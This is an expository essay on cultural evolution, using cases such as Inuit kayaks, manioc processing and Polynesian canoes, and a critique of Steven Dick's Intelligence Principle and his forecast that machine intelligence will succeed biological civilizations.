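# Intelligence and Knowledge in Cultural Evolution, and What Advanced AI Would Change

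## What cultural evolution is, and where intelligence comes into it

Cultural evolution is the change, over years or millennia, in what people learn from one another, such as how to cook, build boats, count, marry, worship and govern. Anthropologists, biologists, psychologists and economists study it, partly with tools borrowed from genetics. A recurring question, still unsettled, is whether culture changes mainly because people are clever, because they know more than their grandparents did, or because some practices outlast others regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

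Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on what cultural evolution is and how intelligence affects it. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven J. Dick (2003) argued that the growth of knowledge and intelligence drives cultural evolution, and that this will eventually pass culture from people to machines. To judge such a claim, we need to know what evolves and how.

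### Culture and its variants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) treats as typical of the field a definition from Richerson and Boyd's *Not By Genes Alone* (2005). They define culture as information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation or records. Skills, beliefs, swear words and the rules of a parliament all count. Eye colour does not, nor does a trick that somebody works out alone and never shows to anyone. Richerson and Boyd had in mind learning from members of one's own species, a limit that no longer fits now that people also learn from machines. They also use "information" loosely, for states of mind in some passages and for the contents of artefacts in others. This does little harm as long as readers don't confuse culture in this sense with "a culture", meaning a people's whole way of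 life.

Cultural variants are competing ideas, practices, tools or values that people can learn from others, such as two ways of tying a net or rival views on whether cousins may marry. Cultural evolution is change in how common these variants are as people produce them, pass them on, and keep or drop them.

Recipes change through variation, transmission and selection. Variation occurs when a cook runs out of butter and uses oil, or misreads the quantity of salt, and makes a new version of the family cake. Transmission occurs when her daughter learns the new version by watching her, or a neighbour asks for the recipe card. Selection occurs because, over the years, a home cook learns far more dishes than she goes on making. She makes the fussy and bland ones once or twice and a few others every month, and only a dish she keeps making has much chance of reaching the next cook. A village's cakes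 can change through selection without anyone having planned the change.

The comparison with genes is limited because a cultural trait can recur without being copied. A guest who enjoys a sponge cake, for example, may go home and bake one from a recipe she already knew. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and like-minded researchers hold that most transmission works this way, with learners rebuilding what they have met out of what they already think and remember. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) contrast baby names, which parents take intact from the existing stock, with the story of Cinderella, which keeps its pumpkin coach even though nobody retells it word for word. They place both on one continuum and treat where a given custom falls as an empirical question.

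Cumulative culture is culture that people have improved over generations beyond what any one of them could invent alone. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce it to four core steps: somebody changes a behaviour, others learn the change, it improves performance, and the sequence repeats. These steps require little intelligence. In an experiment they describe, a homing pigeon learned a route over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a novice. The experimenters then kept replacing the more experienced bird in each pair with a new novice, for five "generations". These chains of birds ended up with shorter routes than single birds or unchanging pairs that had repeatedly flown the same journey. Even exceeding what one individual could invent does not clearly separate humans from other animals, since *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex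 to innovate alone* (2024) found that bumblebees can learn from others a behaviour too complex for them to come up with alone. Human cumulative culture differs in being open-ended. People combine old inventions into new ones and then find new uses for the results, whereas the pigeons improved only their route, which had a fixed optimum.

Whether a cultural variant is "better" depends on what it is better for. A variant is adaptive if it helps something survive and spread, and that something may be the learner's genes, a group, or the variant itself. A variant can help one of these without helping the others. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) mentions people who seek spiritual perfection in celibate seclusion. Their prestige may attract imitators, and celibacy would then spread even though it keeps those who practice it from passing on their genes.

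### Intelligence without knowledge, and knowledge without intelligence

Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish intelligence from knowledge. Intelligence is the ability of a person or machine to solve new problems, as distinct from what they already know. Knowledge is stored information that helps get things done, whether or not its users can explain why it works.

For about forty years, the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland had plenty of intelligence but too little knowledge. In the 1820s, as Boyd and colleagues reconstruct it, an epidemic killed the older and more knowledgeable members of this isolated group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Without these tools, the Inuit could not hunt caribou or efficiently catch the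 char that filled the local streams. They remembered the tools and needed them, because their numbers were falling, but nobody managed to recreate them. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and the population grew. Normal human intelligence and a clear memory of the goal had not been enough to recover the tools in two generations. A small, hungry group has little time for experiments, though, so people in better conditions might be able to reinvent a kayak.

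Manioc processing is a contrasting example. The root, also called cassava, is a good source of starch, but it can release hydrogen cyanide unless cooks process it first. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose example the Stanford entry *Cultural Evolution* retells, points out that the bitter taste disappears before the root is safe and that the symptoms of poisoning appear only well after the meal. A clever cook who stopped once the bitterness had gone would therefore poison the family despite having reasoned sensibly. People who follow the full procedure are as intelligent as anyone else, but they don't have to work out why it is needed for it to protect them.

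In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams uses an example to distinguish intelligence from knowledge. Plato and Aristotle were almost certainly more intelligent than most people now alive, but a preschool child who has heard that the Earth goes round the Sun has a more accurate picture of the universe than either of them had.

### Stages, or no direction

A people can lose the kayak, so culture does not always advance. Many nineteenth-century thinkers supposed that it did. In the model that Dick associates with the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, societies pass through well-defined stages, from simple and lower to complex and higher. Most social scientists have since judged this too simple. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, writes that evolutionary thinking as a whole fell out of favour in the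 social sciences of the early twentieth century, partly through its association with eugenics and partly because scholars took evolution to mean inevitable progress along fixed stages. Mesoudi calls that a misreading. Darwin pictured evolution as a branching tree, with no fixed order from lower to higher.

The Darwinian models now in use go back to books by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981 and by Boyd and Richerson in 1985, who adapted the mathematics of population genetics. A modeller specifies who learns from whom and by what rule, then calculates how common each variant becomes. The method doesn't imply that culture changes in any particular direction. A society may end up with more tools, fewer tools or just different ones, depending on the variants available, how its people learn and their surroundings.

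Long upward trends remain possible, and human technology has had one, but in these models a trend results from particular conditions and can end badly. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) reviews a family of models in which a larger population produces more innovations, and existing innovations recombine into further ones. Growth accelerates, roughly as it has in history. In the more complex versions, however, the most common stable end state contains neither humans nor their culture. The models leave out any collective effort to steer the process, so they are a poor forecast, but this outcome is very different from the steady progress Spencer described.

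### Where intelligence can act

People can still use intelligence when they invent a variant, improve what they have copied, or choose what or whom to copy. The West Greenland kayak keel, another case from Boyd and colleagues, involved all three and a good deal of luck.

When firearms reached West Greenland, hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could pick up a gun and aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the boat, which did not help. He then fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, modeled on the rudders of European ships, but it was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. Some younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because of his standing. They were embarrassed by their crude rudders and hid them below the waterline. The hidden plates turned out to steady the boat well enough to shoot from, and hunters made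 small improvements to them over the next fifty years.

Reimer's trials were deliberate invention, but they did not quite succeed. The younger men chose a good person to copy without knowing which features of his design were worth copying. Embarrassment led to the decisive change. The long tinkering afterwards looks most like guided variation, in which learners deliberately improve what they have copied before passing it on.

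Guided variation and choice among variants both make better practices more common, but Acerbi and Mesoudi explain that only choice needs variety in the population to work on. In a toy model, let *p* be the share of households that use the better of two recipes. If every household compares its recipe with that of one other household, picked at random, and switches when the other's is better, the share rises in each round by *p*(1 − *p*). That is 25 percentage points when half the households have the better recipe, about one point when one household in a hundred has it, and zero when none has. Now suppose instead that households don't compare recipes, but each one with the worse recipe has a 5 per cent chance per round of discovering the better one through its own tinkering. The share then rises by 0.05(1 − *p*), which is largest when no household has the better recipe yet.

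Judging variants may take very little intelligence. People can try two and keep the one that works better. When the results are hard to interpret, they fall back on rules of thumb, such as copying the majority or the expert. Boyd and colleagues imagine a man whose uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew. The nephew copies all three features, though only the plait matters. Another hunter might copy the design of the best bowyer at home and the plaiting of the best hunter in the next community. His bow could then be better than any in the previous generation, even though nobody had invented anything.

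Improving on what one copies is difficult. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) describes a tournament between learning strategies in which those that refined existing solutions generally did poorly where the solutions were still crude, though selective refinement could succeed. In a society full of highly refined products, few individuals could devise a car or a telephone as good as the ones already on sale. Learners also change what they copy without trying to improve it, as storytellers do when a tale drifts towards its most memorable details. *Culture without copying or selection* stresses that such changes can all go in the same direction without depending on intelligence or insight.

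### Selection that nobody intends

In 1908 the French philosopher Alain remarked that every boat is copied from another boat, and that nobody copies a very bad one because it sinks after a voyage or two. He concluded that the sea shapes the boats. Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, tested a version of this idea on Polynesian canoes. From descriptions published in the 1930s, they coded 134 design traits in 11 island groups. Ninety-six of the traits were functional, such as the way builders attached the outrigger, and 38 were symbolic, such as carved figureheads. To measure how far the designs of two island groups had diverged, they divided the number of traits that only one group had by the number that at least one had. Functional traits had diverged less than symbolic ones. When Rogers and Ehrlich randomly reassigned these labels 10,000 times,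 a difference at least as large appeared only 56 times.

This pattern could have arisen because crews drowned in badly built canoes. In simulations of some long voyages, about half of those who set out died. Rogers and Ehrlich acknowledge that the pattern could also have arisen because careful builders refused to change a hull that worked. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* (2024) also warns that selection on canoe structure is difficult to separate from people's biases in what they copy. The canoe evidence shows that function mattered, but not whether it mattered through shipwreck or through good judgement.

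*The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* discusses a test Boyd has proposed for telling intelligent design from inheritance. If intelligence drives adaptation, the influence of history should be short-lived, because people who design their own solutions should pay little attention to what their ancestors did unless the old way is still the best. By this test, the Polar Inuit kayak looks more like an inheritance. Around 1900, nearly forty years after the migrants came, it still resembled the large, broad kayak of Baffin Island, and it returned to the small, sleek West Greenland form only over the next half century.

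Nobody has measured how much each force matters in general. Richerson and Boyd acknowledged in 2005 that the quantitative roles of the forces in concrete cases were "scarcely known", and that they had mostly had to pick examples in which a single process arguably dominated. In 2024 Richerson and colleagues called the forces that work through people's decisions "quite important" alongside chance and natural selection. That is a judgement from theory and history, and the boundary between these forces and natural selection is blurred. For instance, political leaders often choose to go to war, but natural selection largely determines which side's institutions survive it.

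Dick's claim is far stronger than anything in this literature. His Intelligence Principle holds that culture evolves chiefly through the effort to keep, improve and pass on both knowledge and intelligence, with the corollary that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Dick describes it as a hybrid of Spencer and Darwin, in which culture has no fixed stages but moves towards greater intelligence. This raises the questions of whether culture evolved this way in the past, whether societies adopt whatever makes them more intelligent, and, if they do, whether it follows that AI will replace people as the maker of culture.

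## The Intelligence Principle and the argument for a postbiological future

Dick arrived at the Intelligence Principle by asking what very old civilizations elsewhere in the universe would be like. He argued that most would be postbiological, meaning that most of their intelligence would be artificial. People who search for their signals tend instead to picture living beings who are older and wiser than humans but not very different. The argument takes its long timescales from astronomy, but the step from living beings to machines depends on how culture evolves. If that step is sound, it should hold on Earth too.

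### Two claims in one sentence

According to the Intelligence Principle, the pursuit of knowledge and intelligence is "the central driving force of cultural evolution", and societies will improve intelligence wherever they can.

The driver claim and the adoption claim could each be true without the other. Societies might adopt every device that makes them more intelligent even if religion and war have shaped most of history. People might also refuse to build a machine cleverer than themselves, even if intelligence has driven most cultural change so far. The forecast about AI depends mainly on the adoption claim, but the driver claim lends it some support, because a pursuit that has outweighed all others in the past will probably do so again.

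Dick argues for the Intelligence Principle from everyday life and prehistory. Individuals, groups and societies try to learn more because it gives them an edge, and they generally see better education, information and technology as advantages. In prehistory, a larger brain and greater intelligence let *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids, our closest extinct relatives. Dick expects the same to hold in cultural evolution. Any society that could raise its intelligence, whether through biotechnology, genetic engineering or AI, would therefore do so, or fail to do so "at its own peril".

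The everyday examples are about knowledge, though, while the prehistoric one is about intelligence. Dick ties a species' intelligence to the size and structure of its brain, and he says the human brain has not changed in these respects for 100,000 years. By his dates, human culture flourished between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, at least 40,000 years after the brain took its present form. Farming, cities and science followed with no further change in the brain, so improvements in intelligence, in this sense, cannot have driven any of these developments. A fixed level of intelligence may have made them possible while growing knowledge drove them. In that case, history contains no examples of societies raising their species' intelligence, and AI would be one of their first chances to try.

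A society that declines to improve its intelligence may lose out to a neighbour that accepts, or to AI, which Dick mentions as a possible competitor. A society with no rivals and no AI would face neither danger. More intelligence in the world also need not benefit the society that produced it. In the comparison with hominids, the larger brains belonged to the species that won. If AI displaces the people who built it, copies of the AI spread, and the builders are in the position of the hominids who died out.

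### How Dick gets to one in a million

The argument has three stated premises: civilizations could be billions of years old, they may last far longer than a century, and in the long run cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution.

Dick puts the universe at 13.7 billion years old and the oldest Sun-like stars at about 12.5 billion. If intelligence usually takes about five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first civilizations could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago.

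Lifetimes are much harder to estimate because we know of only one civilization, our own, which had used radio for about a century when Dick wrote. He cites estimates that an impact bad enough to bring down civilization might happen every 300,000 years, and that mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come tens of millions of years apart. A civilization with no defence against such events would last between a century and tens of millions of years. One that could prevent them, or had settled in space, might last billions of years. Dick thinks it too pessimistic to suppose that even a nuclear world war would end civilization for good.

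The premise about cultural evolution mostly concerns speed. Natural selection takes a very long time to change a brain noticeably, whereas cultural change can transform a civilization in a few thousand years. Dick also assumes that machines can match human intelligence. He knew that philosophers disputed this, and replied that it would seem more plausible the more time engineers had to work on it.

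He then sorts civilizations by how long they last, counting from the arrival of radio and electronic computers. Those that last less than 100 years are biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years, there may be a transition, with human-machine hybrids alongside genetically engineered people. Beyond 1,000 years, he writes, the change to a postbiological civilization will "almost certainly" have happened. Electronic computers first appeared in the 1940s, so humanity is near the end of the biological stage. Nobody has observed such a transition, so the boundaries between the stages are based on predictions for Earth by experts in AI and robotics.

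Dick's best-known figure, that one civilization in a million is still biological, comes from simple division. If civilizations arise at a steady rate, each lasts *L* years, and each is biological for its first *b* years, then the share that is biological at any given moment is *b*/*L*. Dick assumes a biological phase of 1,000 years and a total lifetime of a billion years, which gives one in a million. With the same biological phase, the share is one in ten thousand if civilizations last 10 million years, and one in ten if they last 10,000 years. If they die within their first 1,000 years, all of them are biological. The figure therefore depends mostly on the guess about lifetime, which is the premise with the least evidence behind it.

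The number also describes the mix of civilizations in existence at a given moment, not humanity's chance of becoming postbiological. Suppose that 99 civilizations in every 100 destroy themselves after a thousand years, just before machines take over, and that the remaining one becomes postbiological and lasts a billion years. Because the long-lived civilizations accumulate while the others die out, only about one in ten thousand of those in existence at any moment would be biological. Yet 99 per cent of all civilizations would never have become postbiological, so the odds of any particular species doing so would be very poor.

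The estimate depends just as heavily on there being no exceptions. If one in a hundred billion-year civilizations chose to stay biological and succeeded, the biological share would be about one in a hundred, ten thousand times Dick's figure. His one-in-a-million figure therefore presupposes the strictest form of the adoption claim, that *any* society would improve its intelligence if it could, so it cannot be evidence for that claim.

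### From Butler to Dick, and after

The worry that machines will displace people long predates the computer. Dick cites the English writer Samuel Butler, who complained in an 1863 newspaper piece that machines were gaining ground on people and that more men every day were devoting their lives to tending them. Butler was describing dependence, which doesn't require machines to be intelligent.

A century later, Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966) that any society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to domination by them. It could prevent this only by keeping the machines distinctly less intelligent than itself and by destroying them or wiping their memories at regular intervals. This does not fit easily with "at its own peril", because a society that developed such machines to avoid the risk of losing to its rivals would,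 on their account, be dominated by the machines instead.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the word "postbiological" in *Mind Children* (1988) for a world in which cultural change has swept the human race away and its "artificial progeny" have taken its place. He expected machines as complex as people within a century and thought people could be proud of such descendants. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a gentler route, in which people choose to have their brains scanned and live on as software. The physicist Frank Tipler predicted in 1994 that a machine at least as intelligent as a person was about thirty years away. He did not necessarily expect such machines to take over, and he thought they would make people's lives better.

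These writers agreed that machines would become very intelligent but disagreed about whether this would bring people subjection, replacement, a new form of life or simply better tools. Dick's principle does not settle this, because it implies only that intelligence will increase, not who will have it or on what terms.

Dick contributed a general reason to expect a postbiological future. In 2006, he wrote in *The Postbiological Universe* that MacGowan and Ordway, and later Paul Davies and Seth Shostak, had raised the subject, but that it had not received the attention it deserved "from its foundation in cultural evolution". Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated from the progress of computing in their time. A principle of cultural evolution would apply to any society with culture, whatever its computers were like, and Dick needed that generality to reach conclusions about civilizations nobody has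 seen.

Later writers have used the principle in the same way. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, quotes it in full and argues that it should guide every alien civilization towards exploring space and creating AI, and possibly towards a postbiological life. He expects such civilizations to send out intelligent probes that repair and copy themselves using raw materials found on the way. He grants that even human cultural evolution has no complete theory, and that an alien culture might reject the postbiological phase for religious or philosophical reasons.

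Miletić still thinks it safe to say that every such culture will seek to survive by gathering resources and growing in intelligence. He adds that disasters threaten any planet sooner or later and that space is deadly to carbon-based life, so a species that wants to outlast its planet needs machines that can work there. This is a good reason to build capable machines, whether or not intelligence is the main force in culture, but it does not show that a civilization would become postbiological. People could send intelligent probes to other stars and go on living as they do now. Tipler had imagined this arrangement, with self-copying machines that were as intelligent as humans but still controlled by a biological species.

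### What supports "central"

Dick calls one force central, but he acknowledges that no widely accepted theory or mechanism of cultural evolution exists. He reaches this conclusion after surveying sociobiology, memetics (the study of ideas as self-copying units) and Boyd and Richerson's population-genetic models. He adds that even a good theory could not predict the future of our own culture. He therefore extrapolates from current trends, helped by "only the most general evolutionary concepts", and says he *adopts* the Intelligence Principle to sort out priorities among those trends.

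One of Dick's reasons is that other technologies can be seen as serving intelligence. Biotechnology is a step toward AI, nanotechnology will help to build it, and space travel will spread it. This argument ranks technologies by how much they might contribute to one particular future. It doesn't show what made languages, religions, marriage customs or states change in the past. Dick allows that culture may have many other driving forces, but asserts that none can be as fundamental or as strong as intelligence.

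To show that intelligence is central, we would have to compare it with other possible causes of cultural change, such as conformity, prestige, conquest and chance, and find that culture would have changed far less without it. Some such evidence exists, for example on whether people understand the technologies they improve, but Dick does not use it. In his conclusion he calls the improvement of intelligence "a central driving force" rather than "the" central one, which is easier to defend, but the 2006 abstract uses "the" again.

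Lupisella, who edited a later book with Dick, imagines a different future. In *Cosmocultural Evolution*, he defines culture as the collective expression of what its members value, and he envisions a "post-intelligent, post-technological universe" in which moral and creative pursuits largely drive evolution. He has no more data on the far future than Dick has. But a reader could reach his conclusion by extrapolating from the growth of art, law and moral concern as easily as Dick's by extrapolating from computing.

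Dick could weaken "central" and keep his forecast. Even if intelligence was a minor influence on most of history, most intelligence will still end up artificial if societies adopt every machine that makes them more intelligent and such machines keep improving. Many exceptions to the adoption claim, however, would undermine the forecast.

### Whether advantage adds up to a direction

If those who know more tend to win, competition can keep pushing the world towards more knowledge and intelligence. When one state trains more engineers, its rival has to do the same, and both end up with more engineers even if neither has gained on the other. But this growth continues only as long as each further step is worth the resources it takes.

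The archaeologist Joseph Tainter doubts that it always will be. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning summarizes his theory in her chapter surveying social evolution in Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009). He argues that societies solve their problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, specialists and research. Each addition takes more resources and brings less benefit than the one before, until solving a problem is no longer worth the resources it takes. Tainter regards collapse as a rational adjustment to this, from which some members of the society benefit. If he is right, a society that gained from knowledge at every stage of its rise can later benefit from shedding the institutions that produced it.

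The spread of a practice also doesn't show that it was good for those who took it up. Denning writes that many archaeologists now see the beginnings of farming as a fallback for people who had used up the food that was easy to get, not as the obvious improvement on hunting and gathering it once seemed. This counts against the common view that societies choose what benefits them. But it also gives Dick's argument some support, since it means that a society might adopt AI widely without being better off for it.

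Anthropologists have further reasons to distrust theories that give cultural evolution a direction. Denning recounts that the old theories ranked societies in fixed stages, from savagery through barbarism to civilization. The European and American writers who proposed them put their own societies at the top, which helped to justify those societies' rule over the rest. Many anthropologists are still uncomfortable counting these writers among the founders of their discipline. Most social scientists now prefer a multilinear view, in which societies develop along many paths as they adapt to local conditions. Denning observes that scientists writing about extraterrestrial life tend instead to merge all human experience into one story and project it forwards. She objects in particular to the idea that technologies follow one another in a fixed order, which she thinks contradicts abundant evidence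 from the history of technology.

The evidence is less one-sided than the prevailing opinion in the discipline. Peregrine, Ember and Ember, whose 2004 study Denning discusses at length, took a random sample of 20 archaeological cases and found that eight traits formed a scale. Trade between societies was at the bottom, followed by food production, social stratification or slavery, full-time government specialists, full-time craft specialists, states of 10,000 people, towns of more than 1,000 and finally writing. A society with any one of these traits usually had all those below it. When the researchers traced eight regions through time, from the Nile valley to highland Peru, the traits generally appeared in that order, though several often appeared at once. They concluded that cultural evolution has universal patterns.

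Denning doubts that the scale supports such a large conclusion. An earlier test on a well-documented modern case found that such a scale did not correctly predict the order in which traits developed. The method also has trouble when one trait replaces another or disappears, and it doesn't explain why any order should hold. She is more impressed by Stephen Chrisomalis's study of written numbers. He found that societies moved, by several historical routes, from systems that add up repeated signs, like Roman numerals, towards more compact ones like the Hindu-Arabic numerals. This is a real trend, but it covers only one narrow kind of thinking tool, and it is a trend in knowledge among people whose brains stayed the same.

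Dick has a fair answer to part of this criticism. The colonial ladder ranked living peoples, while his principle, at the level of the species, treats all people as equal in intelligence. Earlier writers misused the idea that history has a direction, but that doesn't show it has none. He could also answer that many unpredictable histories can add up to a predictable whole. *The Contours of Cultural Evolution* compares them to a gas, in which each molecule's path depends on countless accidents, yet a simple law relates the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Civilizations might likewise follow a general trend even if nobody could predict the history of any one of them.

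The comparison with the gas law is limited because physicists established that law by measuring gases, whereas Dick has evidence from only one planet, and the transition he predicts has not yet happened there. A law about averages would also allow exceptions, but his estimate leaves little room for them.

Dick does consider one obvious source of exceptions, moral resistance to replacing the human species. He concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil may have underestimated this resistance, and that it would make the American dispute over abortion look minor. He mentions the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who wanted governments to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick replies that such objections ignore cultural evolution and may lose their impact in the long run "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". This is circular, because it assumes that the principle will prevail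 over resistance, which is what he needs to show.

One version of the reply is not circular. Refusal has to succeed in every generation, while adoption may need to happen only once. Suppose a society has a 1 per cent chance per century of giving in, and cannot go back afterwards. Its chance of still holding out after *n* centuries is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 90 per cent after 1,000 years, 37 per cent after 10,000 and one in 23,000 after 100,000. On these made-up numbers, Dick is right about very old civilizations but badly wrong about his thousand-year boundary. The result also depends on the chance of giving in never falling towards zero. A society that got better at enforcing its refusal, or that could reverse a bad decision, might hold out forever.

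### A species that no longer needs its intelligence

The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder imagined the opposite long-run direction in his science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002), in which explorers find that no species has kept its self-awareness for its whole history. The astronomer Ćirković restated the idea as a scientific hypothesis in an essay with the same title. Intelligence is a biological trait, and natural selection preserves it only while it helps its owners' genes survive and spread. A species that had become well adapted to its surroundings might lose its intelligence, much as fish that live in dark caves lose their eyes.

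According to the hypothesis, an intelligent species begins by living directly off its home environment, as humans did for most of their existence. It then invents technology that lets it live in places where it could not survive unaided. Technology also weakens natural selection, because people who would once have died now live. But technology depends on a working society, and over thousands or millions of years every society suffers revolts, wars and breakdowns. In Schroeder's example, people drain a swamp or fill it with devices so that they can live there. As soon as something disrupts the society that maintains the devices, the crocodiles take over again, because they only have to swim and eat. In the long run, the species' scattered descendants adapt physically to their various worlds, and those that can live without tools, culture or records replace those that need them.

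Schroeder adds that mastery makes thinking unnecessary. People no longer reason about how to walk or throw, and one of his characters foresees a species that handles quantum mechanics by instinct and maintains its machines without thinking. In the terms used here, such a species would have kept its knowledge and lost its intelligence. Manioc cooks already rely on knowledge they need not understand, but they can still work out something new. Schroeder's species could not, so it would be in trouble as soon as its environment changed.

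If this can happen, intelligence is an advantage only in certain conditions, and we can infer little about the next million years from the success of *Homo sapiens* over other hominids. Ćirković does not endorse the hypothesis, which he thinks has clear flaws, but he presents it as a scenario that deserves scrutiny even though many people will find it revolting.

He co-wrote the most thorough reply. *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005) concluded that the hypothesis was "quite unlikely", though it called none of its objections decisive. One objection is that there may always be more to discover, in which case intelligence would always remain useful. Another is that civilizations which stayed technological for millions of years should have left large, durable structures in space, and searches of the Sun's neighbourhood have found none.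 The paper also cites Dick's. If machines become the main form of intelligence, natural selection on bodies may no longer decide what happens to it.

Timing also favours Dick, who expects the change to machines within about a thousand years. Schroeder's decline depends on biological evolution and would take far longer, so AI would probably arrive first. But AI might decline in the same way. If AI systems copied themselves and competed for energy and materials, simple systems that needed few resources to reproduce could displace brilliant ones that needed more. Dick assumes that each machine will pass on everything it knows and build better successors, but whether it would do so depends on what its makers or competitors reward.

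Ćirković and colleagues reply that a civilization with the foresight to see the danger of losing its intelligence could surround itself with "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each ready to take over when the others failed. Every mechanism would break down eventually, but the civilization could keep building new ones, and Ćirković and colleagues see no clear reason why the whole system should not last indefinitely. This answers Schroeder's crocodile example, but it also somewhat weakens Dick's argument. A society that can plan well enough to resist natural selection for millions of years can presumably also decide how much of its thinking to leave to machines, and keep to that decision.

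## Whether people must understand a technology to improve it

Researchers disagree about how much people need to understand a tool before they can improve it. If intelligence drives cultural change anywhere, it should do so in technology, where success is easy to judge. Hunters can see whether a bow kills an antelope, for example, so people who understand bows should make better ones than people who don't.

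The disagreement grew out of two explanations of why humans live almost everywhere on Earth. The cognitive-niche view is that humans succeed mainly because individuals reason well about causes, while the cultural-niche view is that they succeed mainly by learning from others what no individual could work out alone.

### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

*The cognitive niche* (2010), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, sets out the argument of John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who introduced the term "cognitive niche". Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey therefore evolve speed or armour, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences, and the contest escalates over many generations. A hunter who reasons about causes can devise a new trap in an afternoon, whereas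 antelopes may need thousands of years to evolve a response. This ability is also useful in new environments, because every environment has causes to reason about.

In Pinker's account, people do this reasoning with intuitive theories, which are everyday assumptions about how objects move, how living things grow and what others want. Language makes each discovery more valuable, since a hunter can share a trick without losing it.

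Pinker illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They burn material from old termite nests there, fan the smoke inside, seal the other exits where smoke escapes, and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the knot made a noise. The others dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of these techniques and improvised the rest. The use of the vine looks improvised, but it would have been hard for Chagnon to tell whether the man had invented it or learned it from his father.

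Boyd and colleagues, who defend the cultural niche, agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but doubt that this is enough. They argue that even the simplest foraging life takes more local knowledge than anyone could work out alone. People get this knowledge by copying others, especially successful others, and sometimes make small improvements. Over generations, the improvements accumulate and recombine into tools that perhaps none of their users can understand.

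This argument requires small improvements to be much easier to make than large ones, and Boyd and colleagues take a geometrical explanation for this from the biologist R. A. Fisher. We can picture every possible bow as a point on a landscape, with better bows on higher ground. Close to any point below the summit, the ground is almost an even slope, so a small step in a random direction leads uphill about half the time. A large random step will probably miss the summit and may well end lower down. Someone who inherits a decent bow can therefore improve it by tinkering, but someone who starts with a stick needs luck or a good theory to make a bow.

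Supporters of the cognitive niche also give copying a role, saying it spreads the effort of each discovery over everyone who benefits. Boyd and colleagues reply that saving effort through copying would not by itself leave a population better off, and a simplified version of their models shows why. Suppose a solution is worth *b*, and working it out always succeeds but takes effort that reduces this benefit by *c*. Copying takes no effort but gives the right solution only with probability *q*. As more people copy, *q* falls, because more of them copy other copiers and end up with a solution to conditions that have since changed. Copying spreads as long as *qb* is greater than *b* − *c*, and stops spreading when the two are equal. At that point everyone gets *b* − *c*, the same as if nobody copied.

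Learning from others therefore has to improve the solutions available, not just make them easier to acquire. It can do so if people copy only when their own evidence is unclear, if they build on what they inherit, or if they choose successful people to copy. This reply doesn't refute Pinker, though, because people who use reasoning to improve what they copy also add to the good solutions available.

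The two views differ more clearly in what they predict users will understand about a tool. If people designed the tool by reasoning and passed that reasoning on with it, users should be able to explain why the design works. If the tool grew out of copying and small changes, many users won't be able to. Boyd and colleagues point to experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary steps. Children copy every step, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones.

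### Starving explorers and forbidden fish

In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage, the sea route along the northern coast of North America. Boyd and colleagues call this the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration, with an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the men left on foot, and all died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their food tins. Yet the island was rich in animals, and the Netsilik Inuit, whose name for its main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived there for almost a thousand years.

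Getting the fat took a lot of knowledge. In winter, seals breathe through holes they keep open in the sea ice. Inuit hunters looked for holes under snow, because seals can hear footsteps on bare ice. A hunter broke the crust with the end of his harpoon, sniffed to check that a seal still used the hole, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He covered most of the hole again, tethered a bit of down over the gap and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Then he struck with a harpoon whose head detached and stayed in the seal, tied to a sinew line. He also needed clothes warm enough to keep him alive during the wait.

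The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, in 1903 and 1904. He went to the Netsilik for help, and they taught him to make clothes from skins, catch seals and handle dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage. Henrich (2023) tells a similar story of 27 experienced frontiersmen who set off for the Pacific and could not catch fish after their fishhook broke.

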